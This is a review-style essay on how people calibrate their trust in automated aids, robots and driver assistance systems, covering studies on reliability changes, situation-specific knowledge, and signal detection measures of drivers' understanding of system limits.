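People differ in how readily they notice a change in reliability. Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso (2015), in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, had 225 people use an aid of varying reliability to search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, and measured how much each person expected automation to be trustworthy. People with high expectations responded more strongly to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it got better or worse. This fits the 1993 finding, described by Lee and See, that people who scored high on complacency detected more of a system's failures.

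One possible explanation is that people learn more from an error they did not expect. A sceptic who sees the aid miss a gun may put it down to machines being unreliable in general, and learn nothing about this one. When Pop and colleagues manipulated what people believed had caused the aid's errors, the difference between the two groups disappeared. They conclude that attributing errors to causes outside the aid helps people understand how its reliability varies across tasks and situations. For example, a screener who blames a miss on a crowded bag can trust the aid less on crowded bags without trusting it less everywhere. However, someone who responds strongly to a change can overreact and still misjudge the aid's reliability.

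People can overestimate or underestimate an aid's reliability depending partly on when a researcher asks. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had people classify ships with automated advice. In one experiment, the reliability of the advice switched from high to low or from low to high. In another, it dropped by various amounts and then recovered. Nobody told participants when the reliability changed. Their estimates lagged behind these changes, so they overestimated an aid that had just got worse and underestimated one that had just improved.

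A person's estimate of an aid's reliability can lag behind a change for many recommendations. Suppose that after each recommendation a person moves their estimate a tenth of the way towards 100 per cent if the aid was right and a tenth of the way towards zero if it was wrong. If their estimate has settled at 90 per cent when the aid's reliability drops to 60 per cent, it will fall, on average, to about 70 per cent after ten more recommendations and about 64 per cent after twenty. If reliability instead rises from 60 to 90 per cent, their estimate will be about 10 points too low after ten recommendations. If a researcher averaged the signed errors of people in both conditions, the errors would cancel out, and the researcher might conclude that people judge reliability very well.

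Rittenberg and colleagues followed such changes more closely by asking about trust after every ten trials. Their 98 participants judged whether a pattern of coloured squares, split 51 to 49 and shown for 1.2 seconds, contained more blue or more orange. An aid gave its recommendation before the pattern appeared. For 53 participants the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over six blocks of 50 trials, and for the other 45 it fell from 100 to 50. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy could vary, but not when or in which direction.

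Trust started high in the falling group and then declined with the aid's reliability. It also declined in the rising group, although the aid was getting better. In a further experiment where reliability rose from 70 to 100 per cent, trust increased. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after an encounter with an unreliable aid, and advise against giving people an improving system until it works well enough. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system", so the ratings reflect trust sensitivity. A participant in the rising group could have known that the aid was improving and still not trusted it.

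The design made that knowledge difficult to acquire, because nobody told the participants whether they or the aid had been right. They could only notice whether the aid agreed with them. Let *p* be the proportion of patterns that a participant judges correctly alone and *r* the aid's reliability. With two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent

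rate of agreement = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

As the aid goes from guessing to perfect accuracy, its agreement with someone who is right 60 per cent of the time rises only from 50 to 60 per cent, compared with a rise from 50 to 90 per cent for someone who is right 90 per cent of the time. Less skilled participants therefore had very little evidence that the aid was improving. If the more confident participants were also more skilled, this may help explain why reliability influenced their trust more in the study.

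Smaller changes are also harder to notice. In a 2017 experiment by Yu and colleagues that Rittenberg and colleagues describe, people began with a perfect aid and then used it for 30 trials at each of three lower levels of reliability. Trust declined steadily when the aid was 70 per cent reliable but not when it was 80 or 90 per cent reliable. The review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) likewise finds that people are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability. The reliability of Merritt's aid changed by only 5 points between blocks, so participants had little chance to show that they could follow the changes.

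In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people used an aid in 40 trials of a memory test. Failures affected their trust more than successes did, as Guo and Yang's model assumes. They also showed outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out, and the contrast effect, judging something against what came just before it. If failures affect estimates of reliability in the same way as trust, people will tend to underestimate the reliability of a system whose failures they see.

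People's estimates of an aid's reliability may also depend on how easy its errors are to notice. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Madhavan in which an aid's errors on easily detectable targets reduced people's trust and reliance, even though the aid performed perfectly on difficult ones. Participants who receive no feedback may miss errors on difficult images, so they would underestimate an aid that fails on easy images and overestimate one that fails on hard images, even if both were equally reliable. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examined this kind of effect by varying how conspicuous an aid's errors were and how long people used it.

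*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya et al., 2024) found that participants in a virtual-reality experiment judged a simulated robot's reliability before they had accumulated enough evidence. People may therefore form an estimate early and revise it slowly. An operator who first watches a new delivery robot on a morning when it happens to perform unusually well could overestimate its reliability for some time.

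### Which failures damage a robot's perceived reliability?

A robot can drop an object, freeze, or do the wrong job perfectly, whereas a decision aid's errors are all much alike because each is a wrong answer. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, tested whether people judge these robot failures differently. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that had to put a plastic water bottle into a bin.

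Each participant first saw one of eleven videos. Five showed only a failure. In one the robot slipped, pushing the bottle instead of gripping it, and in another it had a lapse, reaching for the bottle and then freezing for 15 seconds. In the other three it made a mistake, which means it carried out the wrong plan, by putting a reusable thermos in the bin, a stapler in the bin, or a marker pen in a mug. Five more videos showed the same failures followed by a success, and the last showed only a success. Every participant then watched two more successes.

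Before each video, participants bet 2 dollars of their 10-dollar payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. Violette and colleagues counted the confidence as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, giving a score from −5 to +5. Betting on the robot makes sense for someone who thinks it will succeed more than half the time, and having their own money at stake gives people a reason to be honest. But the score is not a percentage, so the robot's true reliability can't be subtracted from it. The robot arm also had no reliability of its own to compare with, because the researchers were steering it by remote control without telling participants. The experiment therefore measures how perceived reliability changes, but not whether it is accurate.

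| Opening video | Average change in score after a failure | Average change after the same failure followed by a success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake with marker | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake with stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake with thermos | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A success with no failure before it raised the score by 1.31. Violette and colleagues conclude that slips and lapses do more damage than mistakes, but they call the evidence for a difference weak. The comparison had a p-value of 0.034, but correcting for the three planned tests raised it to 0.068, above their threshold of 0.05. The slip lowered the score by 1.72 points more than the marker mistake did, which is less than 1.5 times the standard error of that difference. The clearest contrast is between the slip and the thermos mistake, but 42 per cent of the people who saw the thermos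 go into the bin thought the robot had succeeded. Some of the leniency towards mistakes may therefore be failure to notice them. The researchers added the stapler and the marker after finding this problem with the thermos.

The groups whose opening video included a success did not differ significantly, whether or not a failure came before it. After the two further successes, 95 per cent of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those who had seen only a failure in the opening video still gave the robot a lower average score than the others, 3.88 against 4.58.

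Much of the behaviour that Violette and colleagues describe as forgiving is also what we would expect from someone who counts the robot's successes and failures. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a few observations by adding one to the number of successes and dividing by the number of attempts plus two. After a single failure it gives 1/3, so the coin is the better bet. After two more successes it gives 3/5, so the robot is the better bet, but someone who has seen three successes and no failure gets 4/5. The rule therefore predicts both the recovery and the remaining gap. It does not predict that a slip would count for more than a mistake, since the bottle stayed on the table in both cases.

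There may still be a good reason to treat them differently. A robot that picks up a stapler and drops it into the bin has shown that it can grip, carry and release an object. One participant who saw this said he believed in the robot's abilities but was not sure it would pick up the right item. He was distinguishing between handling objects and recognising them, and a single bet on the bottle cannot record that distinction. To find out how well he separates the two, the researchers would have had to ask for two bets, one with the bottle alone on the table and one with it among other objects.

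## How is situational specificity measured in air traffic control and driving?

Automation in air traffic control and in cars often fails under conditions that researchers can list in advance, such as aircraft leaving their planned routes or snow covering the lane markings. Researchers can therefore ask people about each condition separately or observe their behavior in it. Researchers have not called this situational specificity, and most have measured people's trust, knowledge or reaction times rather than their estimates of the automation's reliability. The results are still relevant because the researchers knew where the automation was weak and could check whether its users knew too.

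### Telling controllers where an aid is weak

Air traffic controllers watch for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) had controllers look for conflicts in a real-time simulation with the help of an automated tool. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, where certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group of controllers received a small amount of training that taught them the tool would be less reliable in these scenarios. The other group was not told this.

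As Masalonis had predicted, the trained controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight. In Lee and See's terms, the warning had made their trust more specific. Their overall performance, however, was the same as the other group's. They reported more of the real conflicts, but also more pairs of aircraft that only seemed to be in conflict. Masalonis calls this a bias shift, meaning that they needed less evidence before reporting a conflict but were no better at telling real conflicts from apparent ones. Reporting more readily makes sense in Free Flight, where the controller has to catch what the tool misses, but in normal traffic it mostly adds false alarms.

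The controllers also reported how they had used the tool's information, on a scale that Masalonis had devised. Those who had heard about the tool's weakness were more likely to accept its judgements without question, which was appropriate most of the time. This makes sense because someone who knows where a tool fails has less reason to check it elsewhere.

Trust was related to unquestioning acceptance only in the untrained group. The untrained controllers may have relied mainly on their general attitude to the tool, whereas the trained ones could also consider the kind of traffic.

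### A rerouting aid that was good half the time

Masalonis later helped test the same idea more fully for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) asked 16 volunteers with no experience of managing air traffic flow to reroute simulated flights around storms. In each of ten scenarios, they had four minutes to find new routes for five flights, with six open routes to choose from. A route's score depended on the weather, the delay, and congestion in the volunteer's own and the neighbouring airspace. Looking up a route took three seconds, so checking every route for every flight could involve 90 seconds of waiting.

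In eight of the scenarios, an aid recommended either one route or three. In four of these, its recommendations included the best route for four flights out of five. In the other four, they never included it, although the recommended routes were usually the second or third best of the six. If we count a recommendation as correct when it includes the best route, the aid was 40 per cent reliable across these eight scenarios.

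The aid used one of two algorithms to make its recommendations. Algorithm X worked well for eastbound flights and badly for westbound ones, and Algorithm Y did the reverse. Volunteers could see the flight direction and the algorithm before each scenario began, and they needed both to predict how well the aid would perform. Eight volunteers saw three extra slides explaining this rule and kept a printed reminder. The other eight knew only that the aid's reliability would vary from scenario to scenario.

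Woroch and colleagues explained the rule in words, without percentages, because they were wary of a mistake Wiegmann had reported in 2002. Some people who knew an aid's reliability had tried to agree with it at about that rate. If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, someone who agrees with it on a random 80 per cent of cases will be right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Someone who always agrees will be right 80 per cent of the time. Giving people an exact figure for overall reliability can therefore make their performance worse if they misunderstand how to use it.

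After each scenario, the volunteers rated the aid's performance from 1 to 10. They rated it again at the end of the experiment.

| Group | Average rating after poor recommendations | Average rating after good recommendations | Difference | Average rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4.03 | 7.19 | 3.16 | 7.13 |
| Untrained | 4.75 | 5.46 | 0.71 | 5.00 |

The difference between the two scenario ratings is close to a measure of situational specificity, and it was more than four times as large in the trained group as in the untrained group. Averaging the ratings instead would have hidden most of the effect, giving 5.6 for the trained group and 5.1 for the untrained group.

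Comparing two ratings by the same person also reduces the effect of differences in how people use rating scales. The untrained volunteers rated the physical demands of the task at 5.61 and the trained ones at 2.77, although both groups worked through the same scenarios with a mouse and keyboard. Some of that gap may reflect how different people use a ten-point scale. A person who tends to choose low numbers will choose them after both good and bad recommendations, so subtracting one rating from the other largely cancels out the habit.

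At the end, the trained volunteers rated the aid almost as highly as they had after its good scenarios, and well above the average of their scenario ratings. This is another sign that people do not form an overall judgement by averaging their judgements of individual situations. The final rating may also be a reasonable measure of how useful the aid is, since an aid that is good half the time is quite useful to someone who knows when to rely on it.

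Knowing the rule improved performance only when the volunteers were busy. The groups chose equally good routes in the easier scenarios, where they had to respond to four events in each of two side tasks. The trained group did better in the harder scenarios, which had ten events in each task. Woroch and colleagues explain that people with enough time could compare the routes themselves, whether or not the recommendation was good, while people short of time had to decide whether to accept it unchecked. The two groups also scored the same in the scenarios without an aid, so the trained group was not simply better at rerouting.

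These results need some caution because each group had only eight people. The researchers also ran 195 tests, covering 15 effects (four factors and all their combinations) on 13 measures of performance and opinion, and about ten of those tests would reach significance by chance. The interaction between training and workload (p = 0.003) is unlikely to be one of them. The same is true of the finding that trained volunteers reported relying more on the aid when it was good, while untrained volunteers reported relying on it about equally throughout (p < 0.001).

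The trained volunteers' ratings could also reflect what the slides had told them to expect. They gave each rating before the software showed them the true scores of all the routes, so someone who had checked few alternatives might have applied the rule instead. However, repeating what the slides said would not have produced better routes under pressure.

This experiment showed that people can use specific knowledge when a printed card gives it to them, but operators of real robots usually have to work out the conditions themselves. The small difference in the untrained group's ratings suggests how hard that can be when two conditions matter only in combination.

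### Asking drivers what their cars cannot do

Drivers have no such card for their assistance systems, only an owner's manual that many do not read. Researchers have mostly studied two of these systems. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to stay a set distance behind the vehicle in front. Lane keeping assistance steers to keep the car between the lane markings. With both systems, the driver must still watch the road and take over when the system cannot handle a situation, so the driver is a supervisor in the same sense as the hospital operator.

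Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how drivers' beliefs develop from what they are first told. Each of the 51 participants read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: one that covered all the potential failures, one that left failures out, or one that was wrong. The thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, on drivers' use of in-vehicle automation, reports that incorrect and incomplete beliefs became more realistic with experience. An idealised description raised trust only at first, and drivers who met unexpected limits trusted the system less and less over time.

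Experience can correct drivers' beliefs about a situation only if they have been in it. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed drivers on the road as they learned to use adaptive cruise control (*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*). A later survey, *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2021), cites this study as finding that drivers gradually forgot limits they had read about in the manual but never encountered while driving. Drivers are therefore most likely to forget about rare failures, although they most need that knowledge when one happens.

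DeGuzman and Donmez mention two surveys of the general public. In the first, from 2008, 72 per cent of drivers were unaware of the limitations of the adaptive cruise control in their own cars. In the second, from 2016, only 17 per cent answered a question about such systems correctly. In a 2020 study by Singer and Jenness, drivers received training on a test car that had both systems. Afterwards, most knew that the systems do not work in heavy rain or snow, or with badly faded lane markings. But most still thought that the car would probably or definitely avoid a collision if it came up behind a slow-moving motorcycle.

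Drivers may be judging what is difficult for the car by what they find difficult. This gives the right answer for heavy snow, which is hard for human drivers too, but the wrong one for a motorcycle on a clear day, which people can see easily. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the drivers DeGuzman and Donmez surveyed did not realise that glare, which also dazzles people, causes trouble for lane keeping cameras.

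### Telling knowledge from caution

A driver who knows nothing about the system could score full marks for recognising its limits by answering "yes" every time a researcher asks whether it would have difficulty in some situation. To distinguish this driver from an expert, the questionnaire must also include situations that the system handles well. Signal detection theory then provides one score for how well he tells the two kinds of situation apart and another for how readily he says "yes".

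The calculation starts with two proportions. The hit rate is the share of real limits that the driver correctly names, and the false-alarm rate is the share of invented limits that he wrongly names. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone who names invented limits as often as real ones. The criterion, c, is negative for someone who is biased towards answering "yes" and positive for a bias towards "no".

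Suppose one driver names 80 per cent of the real limits and 30 per cent of the invented ones. The z values are 0.842 and −0.524, so his d′ is about 1.37 and his c is about −0.16. Another driver names 95 per cent of the real limits and 80 per cent of the invented ones. Her z values are 1.645 and 0.842, so her d′ is about 0.80 and her c is about −1.24. She recognises more of the real limits only because she is more cautious and expects trouble nearly everywhere, as her lower c indicates. Her lower d′ indicates that she is less able to tell real limits from invented ones.

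If researchers counted correct answers instead, the ranking of these two drivers would depend on the proportion of invented limits in the questionnaire. With equal numbers of real and invented limits, he gets 75 per cent of the answers right and she gets 57.5 per cent. If four-fifths of the items are real limits, he gets 78 per cent and she gets 80, so she appears to know more. In *Assessing Drivers' Mental Model of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Huang, Yan and He (2023) proposed replacing percentage scores with d′ and c because different studies had scored drivers in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. In a related case study, Huang and He (2023) point out that d′ and c do not depend on how many items of each type a questionnaire contains.

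Both scores depend on which items the questionnaire contains. Nearly everyone would reject an invented limit such as "does not work on Tuesdays", so a few such items would raise drivers' d′. Two questionnaires give comparable scores only if their invented limits are about equally plausible.

The values d′ and c roughly correspond to the two parts of an operator's error. A low d′ means the driver fails to distinguish situations where the system works from those where it does not, which is a failure of situational specificity. An extreme c means he expects too much or too little of the system in general, which is closer to a failure of perceptual accuracy. The match is loose because the answers are only "yes" or "no" and every situation counts equally. Forgetting about snow counts against a driver as much as forgetting about stationary cars, even if he lives where it never snows.

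### What owners know

DeGuzman and Donmez used these methods to compare 102 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assistance or both with 262 people who had never used either system. They asked 51 questions about adaptive cruise control and 38 about lane keeping assistance. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and rated their confidence in each "yes" or "no" from 1 to 7. The researchers scored owners' answers against the manual for their own car, plus well-known limits that the manual left out.

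They treated the system's true capabilities, rather than its limits, as the signal to detect. A driver who leans towards "yes" therefore overestimates what the system can do, and a negative c shows optimism instead of caution.

They measured sensitivity as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, calculated from the confidence ratings. The answers run from a fully confident "yes" to a fully confident "no", with "I don't know" in the middle. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen true capability gets an answer closer to a fully confident "yes" than a randomly chosen false one does, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect knowledge.

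| System | Group | Sensitivity (area under the curve) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Owners | 0.62 | −0.10 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Non-owners | 0.59 | +0.10 |
| Lane keeping assistance | Owners | 0.64 | −0.27 |
| Lane keeping assistance | Non-owners | 0.64 | −0.05 |

The owners knew no more than the non-owners, but they were significantly more inclined to believe that the systems had a given capability. An ordinary score would not have shown this difference, because the groups' scores were about equal. The difference does not show that owning the systems made people optimistic, since people who expect a lot from driver assistance may be more likely to buy it.

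Both groups were close to guessing. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the example drivers with d′ values of 0.80 and 1.37 would have areas under the curve of 0.71 and 0.83. Real drivers, on average, discriminated less well than either. DeGuzman and Donmez also calculated a score that rewarded confident correct answers and penalised confident wrong ones. Someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored 50 per cent, and the four groups averaged between 53 and 56.

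Drivers overestimated the system more often than they underestimated it. They incorrectly answered 39 to 45 per cent of the questions on which a mistake meant overestimating the system, but fewer than 25 per cent of those on which it meant underestimating it. More than a third believed that lane keeping assistance makes evasive steering manoeuvres. Drivers were fairly sure of their wrong answers, with an average confidence between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7.

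Owners may have learned so little partly because they rarely see their systems fail. DeGuzman and Donmez cite a 2016 survey in which 62 per cent of Tesla Autopilot users had experienced unexpected or unusual behaviour at least once, but only 14 per cent more than once. When a system does behave strangely, the driver may not know why. He might notice that the car failed to slow down but not realise that the vehicle ahead was too far to one side for the sensor to detect.

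ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* describes research for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity supported by North American motoring clubs. It reports that drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control improved with use, and that those who encountered rare problems as well as routine traffic ended up understanding it better than those who encountered only routine traffic. This fits the survey if owners mostly encounter routine traffic.

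Such research is most likely to miss drivers who did not buy the car new. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), which has since run a large survey of what drivers know about assistance systems, noted that many earlier studies had questioned recent buyers of new vehicles, although other people drive those vehicles too. Someone who borrows a car or buys it second-hand may never have spoken to a dealer or seen the manual.

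### Does knowledge of limits affect trust?

Among the non-owners in DeGuzman and Donmez's survey, those who distinguished capabilities better trusted the systems less. An increase of 0.1 in the area under the curve was associated with a drop of about 0.16 points on a five-point scale of trust in adaptive cruise control. Non-owners who tended to answer "yes" trusted the systems more.

This looks like the opposite of the air traffic studies, where people who knew about an aid's weaknesses accepted its advice more readily, but the starting points were different. Most mistakes in the driving survey were overestimates, so knowing more usually meant expecting less. In the rerouting experiment, the untrained volunteers couldn't see why the aid's advice was sometimes good and sometimes bad, while the trained ones had learned the rule beforehand and knew when to take the advice. Better knowledge should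 lower trust where people expect too much and raise it where they have given up on a system that works under identifiable conditions.

DeGuzman and Donmez found no significant relationship between knowledge and trust among owners. They calculated that detecting correlations as large as those among non-owners would take 26 people for adaptive cruise control (−0.29) and 74 for lane keeping assistance (−0.17). These numbers seem too low, because by the usual formula an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation requires about 90 people if it is 0.29 and about 270 if it is 0.17. The analysis included 94 owners of adaptive cruise control and 62 of lane keeping assistance, so the study had little chance of finding the weaker relationship if it existed. The estimates for owners were in the same direction as those for non-owners.

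Based on these results, DeGuzman and Donmez suggest that teaching drivers every limit is impractical, and that it may be better to teach them that the systems can fail and that drivers must keep watching the road. In signal detection terms, this would change drivers' bias but not their sensitivity. That may be enough for someone who has to watch the road anyway and loses little by braking. It would help much less with a fleet of hospital robots, because an operator who knows only that robots sometimes fail cannot decide which one to watch.

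### From answers to braking

In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) tested whether drivers who know more about the limits of adaptive cruise control react faster when it reaches one. They used a driving simulator with a full car cab and a 360-degree screen. They first gave 231 people four multiple-choice questions about such systems. People with no more than one correct answer could join a "weak" mental model group, and people with three or four could join a "strong" one. The 91 people who got two right could not take part.

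The researchers then widened the gap between the groups. All 80 drivers learned how to switch the system on and set the speed, but only the strong group saw descriptions and diagrams of its limits. During a 20-minute practice drive, a researcher in the car answered the strong group's questions in detail and gave the weak group only basic instructions.

Gaspar and colleagues included events in the test drives that might exceed the system's abilities, such as a slow motorcycle, a work zone, and a vehicle ahead that was not centred in the lane. Cars in the next lane usually made it harder to swerve around the obstacle. Drivers in the strong group generally responded faster when the system failed to detect something ahead. The researchers attribute the weak group's delay to uncertainty about what the system would do.

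That explanation fits the idea that people use mental models to make predictions. A driver who knows that the system may miss a motorcycle can brake as soon as he sees one, while a driver who is unsure has to wait to see whether the car slows by itself. But the groups differed before the training as well as after it. People who already knew about adaptive cruise control may have been more interested in cars or more experienced with the system, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of such differences.

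Fast braking could also come from general caution. The simulator drives help to distinguish this from specific knowledge because they included some difficult events in which the system did respond. A driver who distrusts the system everywhere will brake early in every event, whereas a driver with specific knowledge will brake early only for what the system misses. Researchers could apply the same signal detection formulas to interventions, counting each as a hit if the system needed help and a false alarm if it did not. A driver who intervened in 90 per cent of the events that needed it and 20 per cent of those that did not would have a d′ of about 2.1.

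Some evidence suggests that knowledge affects where people choose to use a system, as well as how fast they react. Gaspar and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Dickie and Boyle, who grouped drivers by whether they were aware of the limits of adaptive cruise control, unaware, or unsure. Unaware and unsure drivers were more likely to use it in hazardous conditions, such as on curvy roads. As in the paved-ground example, specific knowledge helps here by letting people hand over the right part of the work.

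Drivers who know a system's limits do not always act on that knowledge. In a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, which DeGuzman and Donmez describe, drivers used a car with both systems after training on their limits. An inflatable model of a stationary car then appeared in the road, and the system did not brake for it. Although they saw it before the impact, 28 per cent of the drivers did not take over in time. In interviews, many of those who crashed said that they had trusted the car or expected it to cope. They had been told about the limits but did not apply them to the object in front of them.

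### What ratings, questionnaires and behaviour capture

These results show why a researcher might draw different conclusions about the same person from different measures. Suppose a driver says on a questionnaire that adaptive cruise control has trouble with stationary cars and rates his trust in it at four out of five, but brakes late when he approaches a stationary car. His answers could still be honest. The questionnaire measured what he could recall when asked about stationary cars, while the late braking shows what he expected on the road without a prompt.

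Trust ratings are quick to collect, and researchers can repeat them after every scenario, as in the rerouting experiment. DeGuzman and Donmez asked drivers for only one overall trust rating per system, which cannot show situational specificity. Even with separate ratings for each situation, there is no true value to compare them with.

Questionnaires about a system's limits have correct answers and can cover dozens of situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. However, most of the correct answers come from manuals, which seldom state how often the system copes with each situation. A manual may list both rain and stationary vehicles as limits even if the system copes with one far more often than the other, and a driver who knew the actual rates would get no extra credit.

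Behaviour is closest to what matters for safety, but it also depends on things other than knowledge, such as attention, skill and workload. In the easier rerouting scenarios, people who could not tell good recommendations from bad ones performed as well as people who could, because they had time to check. A researcher looking only at those scores would have missed the difference in what the two groups knew. Staged failures also teach drivers about the system, so a researcher can surprise each driver with a particular failure only once.

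The measures do not always agree. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* that drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it had no effect. In a 2018 simulator study by Körber and colleagues, by contrast, people who had heard less about an automated system's limitations trusted it more, looked less at the road, and took longer to take over. In DeGuzman and Donmez's optional follow-up survey, knowledge did not help predict how likely drivers said they would be to do other things at the wheel once the researchers accounted for trust. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, describes the results on knowledge, trust and reliance as mixed.

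Studies that collect several measures from the same people can best explain these disagreements. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues assessed drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control six times over six months, then had them drive through difficult events in the simulator. Researchers can then check whether the drivers who missed a particular limit of the system on the questionnaire were the ones who braked late when they encountered it.

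None of these methods produces the estimates required by the definition of situational specificity. To get them, a researcher would have to ask a controller what percentage of conflicts the tool detects in normal traffic and what percentage in Free Flight, then compare both answers with the tool's actual detection rates. The researchers could have asked such questions in Masalonis's simulation and the rerouting experiment, because they set or knew how well the automation performed in each condition. The comparison is harder to make for cars on the road, since perhaps nobody outside the manufacturer knows how often a given car model fails to detect a motorcycle.

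## What have studies of robot operators measured?

Researchers who study robot operators usually arrange the robot's failures themselves, so they know how reliable it is at each moment. They could ask operators how often the robot succeeds in each situation and check the answers. In the main experiments, however, researchers recorded how much operators trusted the robot and when operators took over from it, so we can only infer how accurate the operators' beliefs were or how specific they were to each situation.

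### When reliability drops during a run

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people take a real robot through a slalom course. Operators had to pass each gate on the correct side and finish quickly without hitting anything, while also doing secondary tasks. They could let the robot drive itself or switch to a shared mode, in which they steered and the robot helped prevent collisions. The researchers kept the workload high so that operators would need the autonomous mode to finish in time.

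The researchers also programmed the robot to turn the wrong way at certain points. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the three conditions in which reliability dropped early, midway or late in the run. After each wrong turn, operators heard a warning that gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty for them. They filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the robot at the end of each run.

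The drops affected operators' trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. But Desai and colleagues found that people tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. An operator who clips an obstacle in shared mode might therefore trust the robot less, even though he was steering. This makes trust a poor substitute for perceived reliability, because an estimate of how often the robot turns the wrong way should not depend on the operator's own driving.

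Mode switches come closer to reflecting an operator's judgement of the robot at a particular moment. An operator who leaves the autonomous mode when the robot starts to fail, and returns when it recovers, shows the temporal specificity that Lee and See described. Kaniarasu and colleagues counted mode switches and separated those that followed a warning from the rest.

| When reliability dropped | Switches after a warning | Other switches | Share after a warning |
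|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 11 | 114 | 8.8% |
| Middle | 17 | 164 | 9.4% |
| Late | 11 | 83 | 11.7% |

Only 39 of the 400 switches followed a warning. Operators must have had other reasons for most of the rest, perhaps an awkward gate or an obstacle they preferred to steer around themselves. A switch alone is therefore weak evidence that an operator has noticed a drop in reliability.

The speed of the switches is also hard to interpret. In the original analysis, operators took twice as long to leave the autonomous mode when reliability dropped in the middle of the run as when it dropped early. Kaniarasu and colleagues reanalysed only the switches that followed a warning and concluded that people took longer to recognise an early drop. But they had at most 39 such switches, in both directions and spread over three conditions, which is too few to resolve the disagreement.

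People who heard more warnings before switching trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people working with a robot that keeps failing cannot tell its failures from their own, and settle for the easier way of driving. However, the researchers reset the count of warnings to zero at every switch, so operators who seldom left autonomous mode had more time to accumulate them. This way of counting, rather than the operators' beliefs, may be a simpler explanation for the second correlation.

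### Measuring trust while the robot is moving

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust during the run as well as at the end, because a questionnaire at the end cannot show when trust fell. They found that the usual end-of-run questionnaire hid the loss of trust caused by early drops in reliability, and that trust has inertia, changing slowly after the robot's performance changes.

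A questionnaire given at the end of a run can miss an early loss of trust. Suppose an operator's trust starts at 80 out of 100, falls to 40 when the robot fails, and then recovers by 5 points a minute. If the robot fails two minutes into a ten-minute run, the operator's trust is back at 80 by the end, so the questionnaire shows no loss, but average trust over the run is only 64. If the robot fails after eight minutes, the questionnaire shows 50 and the average is 73. A researcher using the questionnaire would conclude that late failures do more damage, while one using the average would conclude that early failures do. The 2013 experiment used the area under a curve of trust over time, which works in the same way as the average.

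The experiment also tested the effect of giving operators feedback about the robot's confidence. *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, gives the sample as 12 people without feedback and 16 with it. Their pay depended on their time, collisions, wrong turns and secondary tasks. Feedback made no difference to trust, but operators who received it divided the driving better between themselves and the robot. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload.

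Operators without feedback were 37 years old on average and those with it were 22, so feedback may not explain all of the difference in how they drove. The better division of driving is still the most interesting result for situational specificity, because it suggests that operators with feedback were better at choosing when to rely on the robot. But they could have done this by following the on-screen indicator, without learning anything about where the robot fails.

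In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people directing a robot arm on a simulated space station could move a trust slider whenever they liked. The arm's performance depended on which algorithm controlled it in that trial. Researchers could measure both perceptual accuracy and situational specificity by having people use the slider to estimate the robot's current success rate instead, then splitting each operator's errors over the run into their average and their variance. These estimates would show whether people had learned how good each algorithm was, although they may be out of date if people move the slider only when they feel like it.

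### When people misjudge the robot's advice

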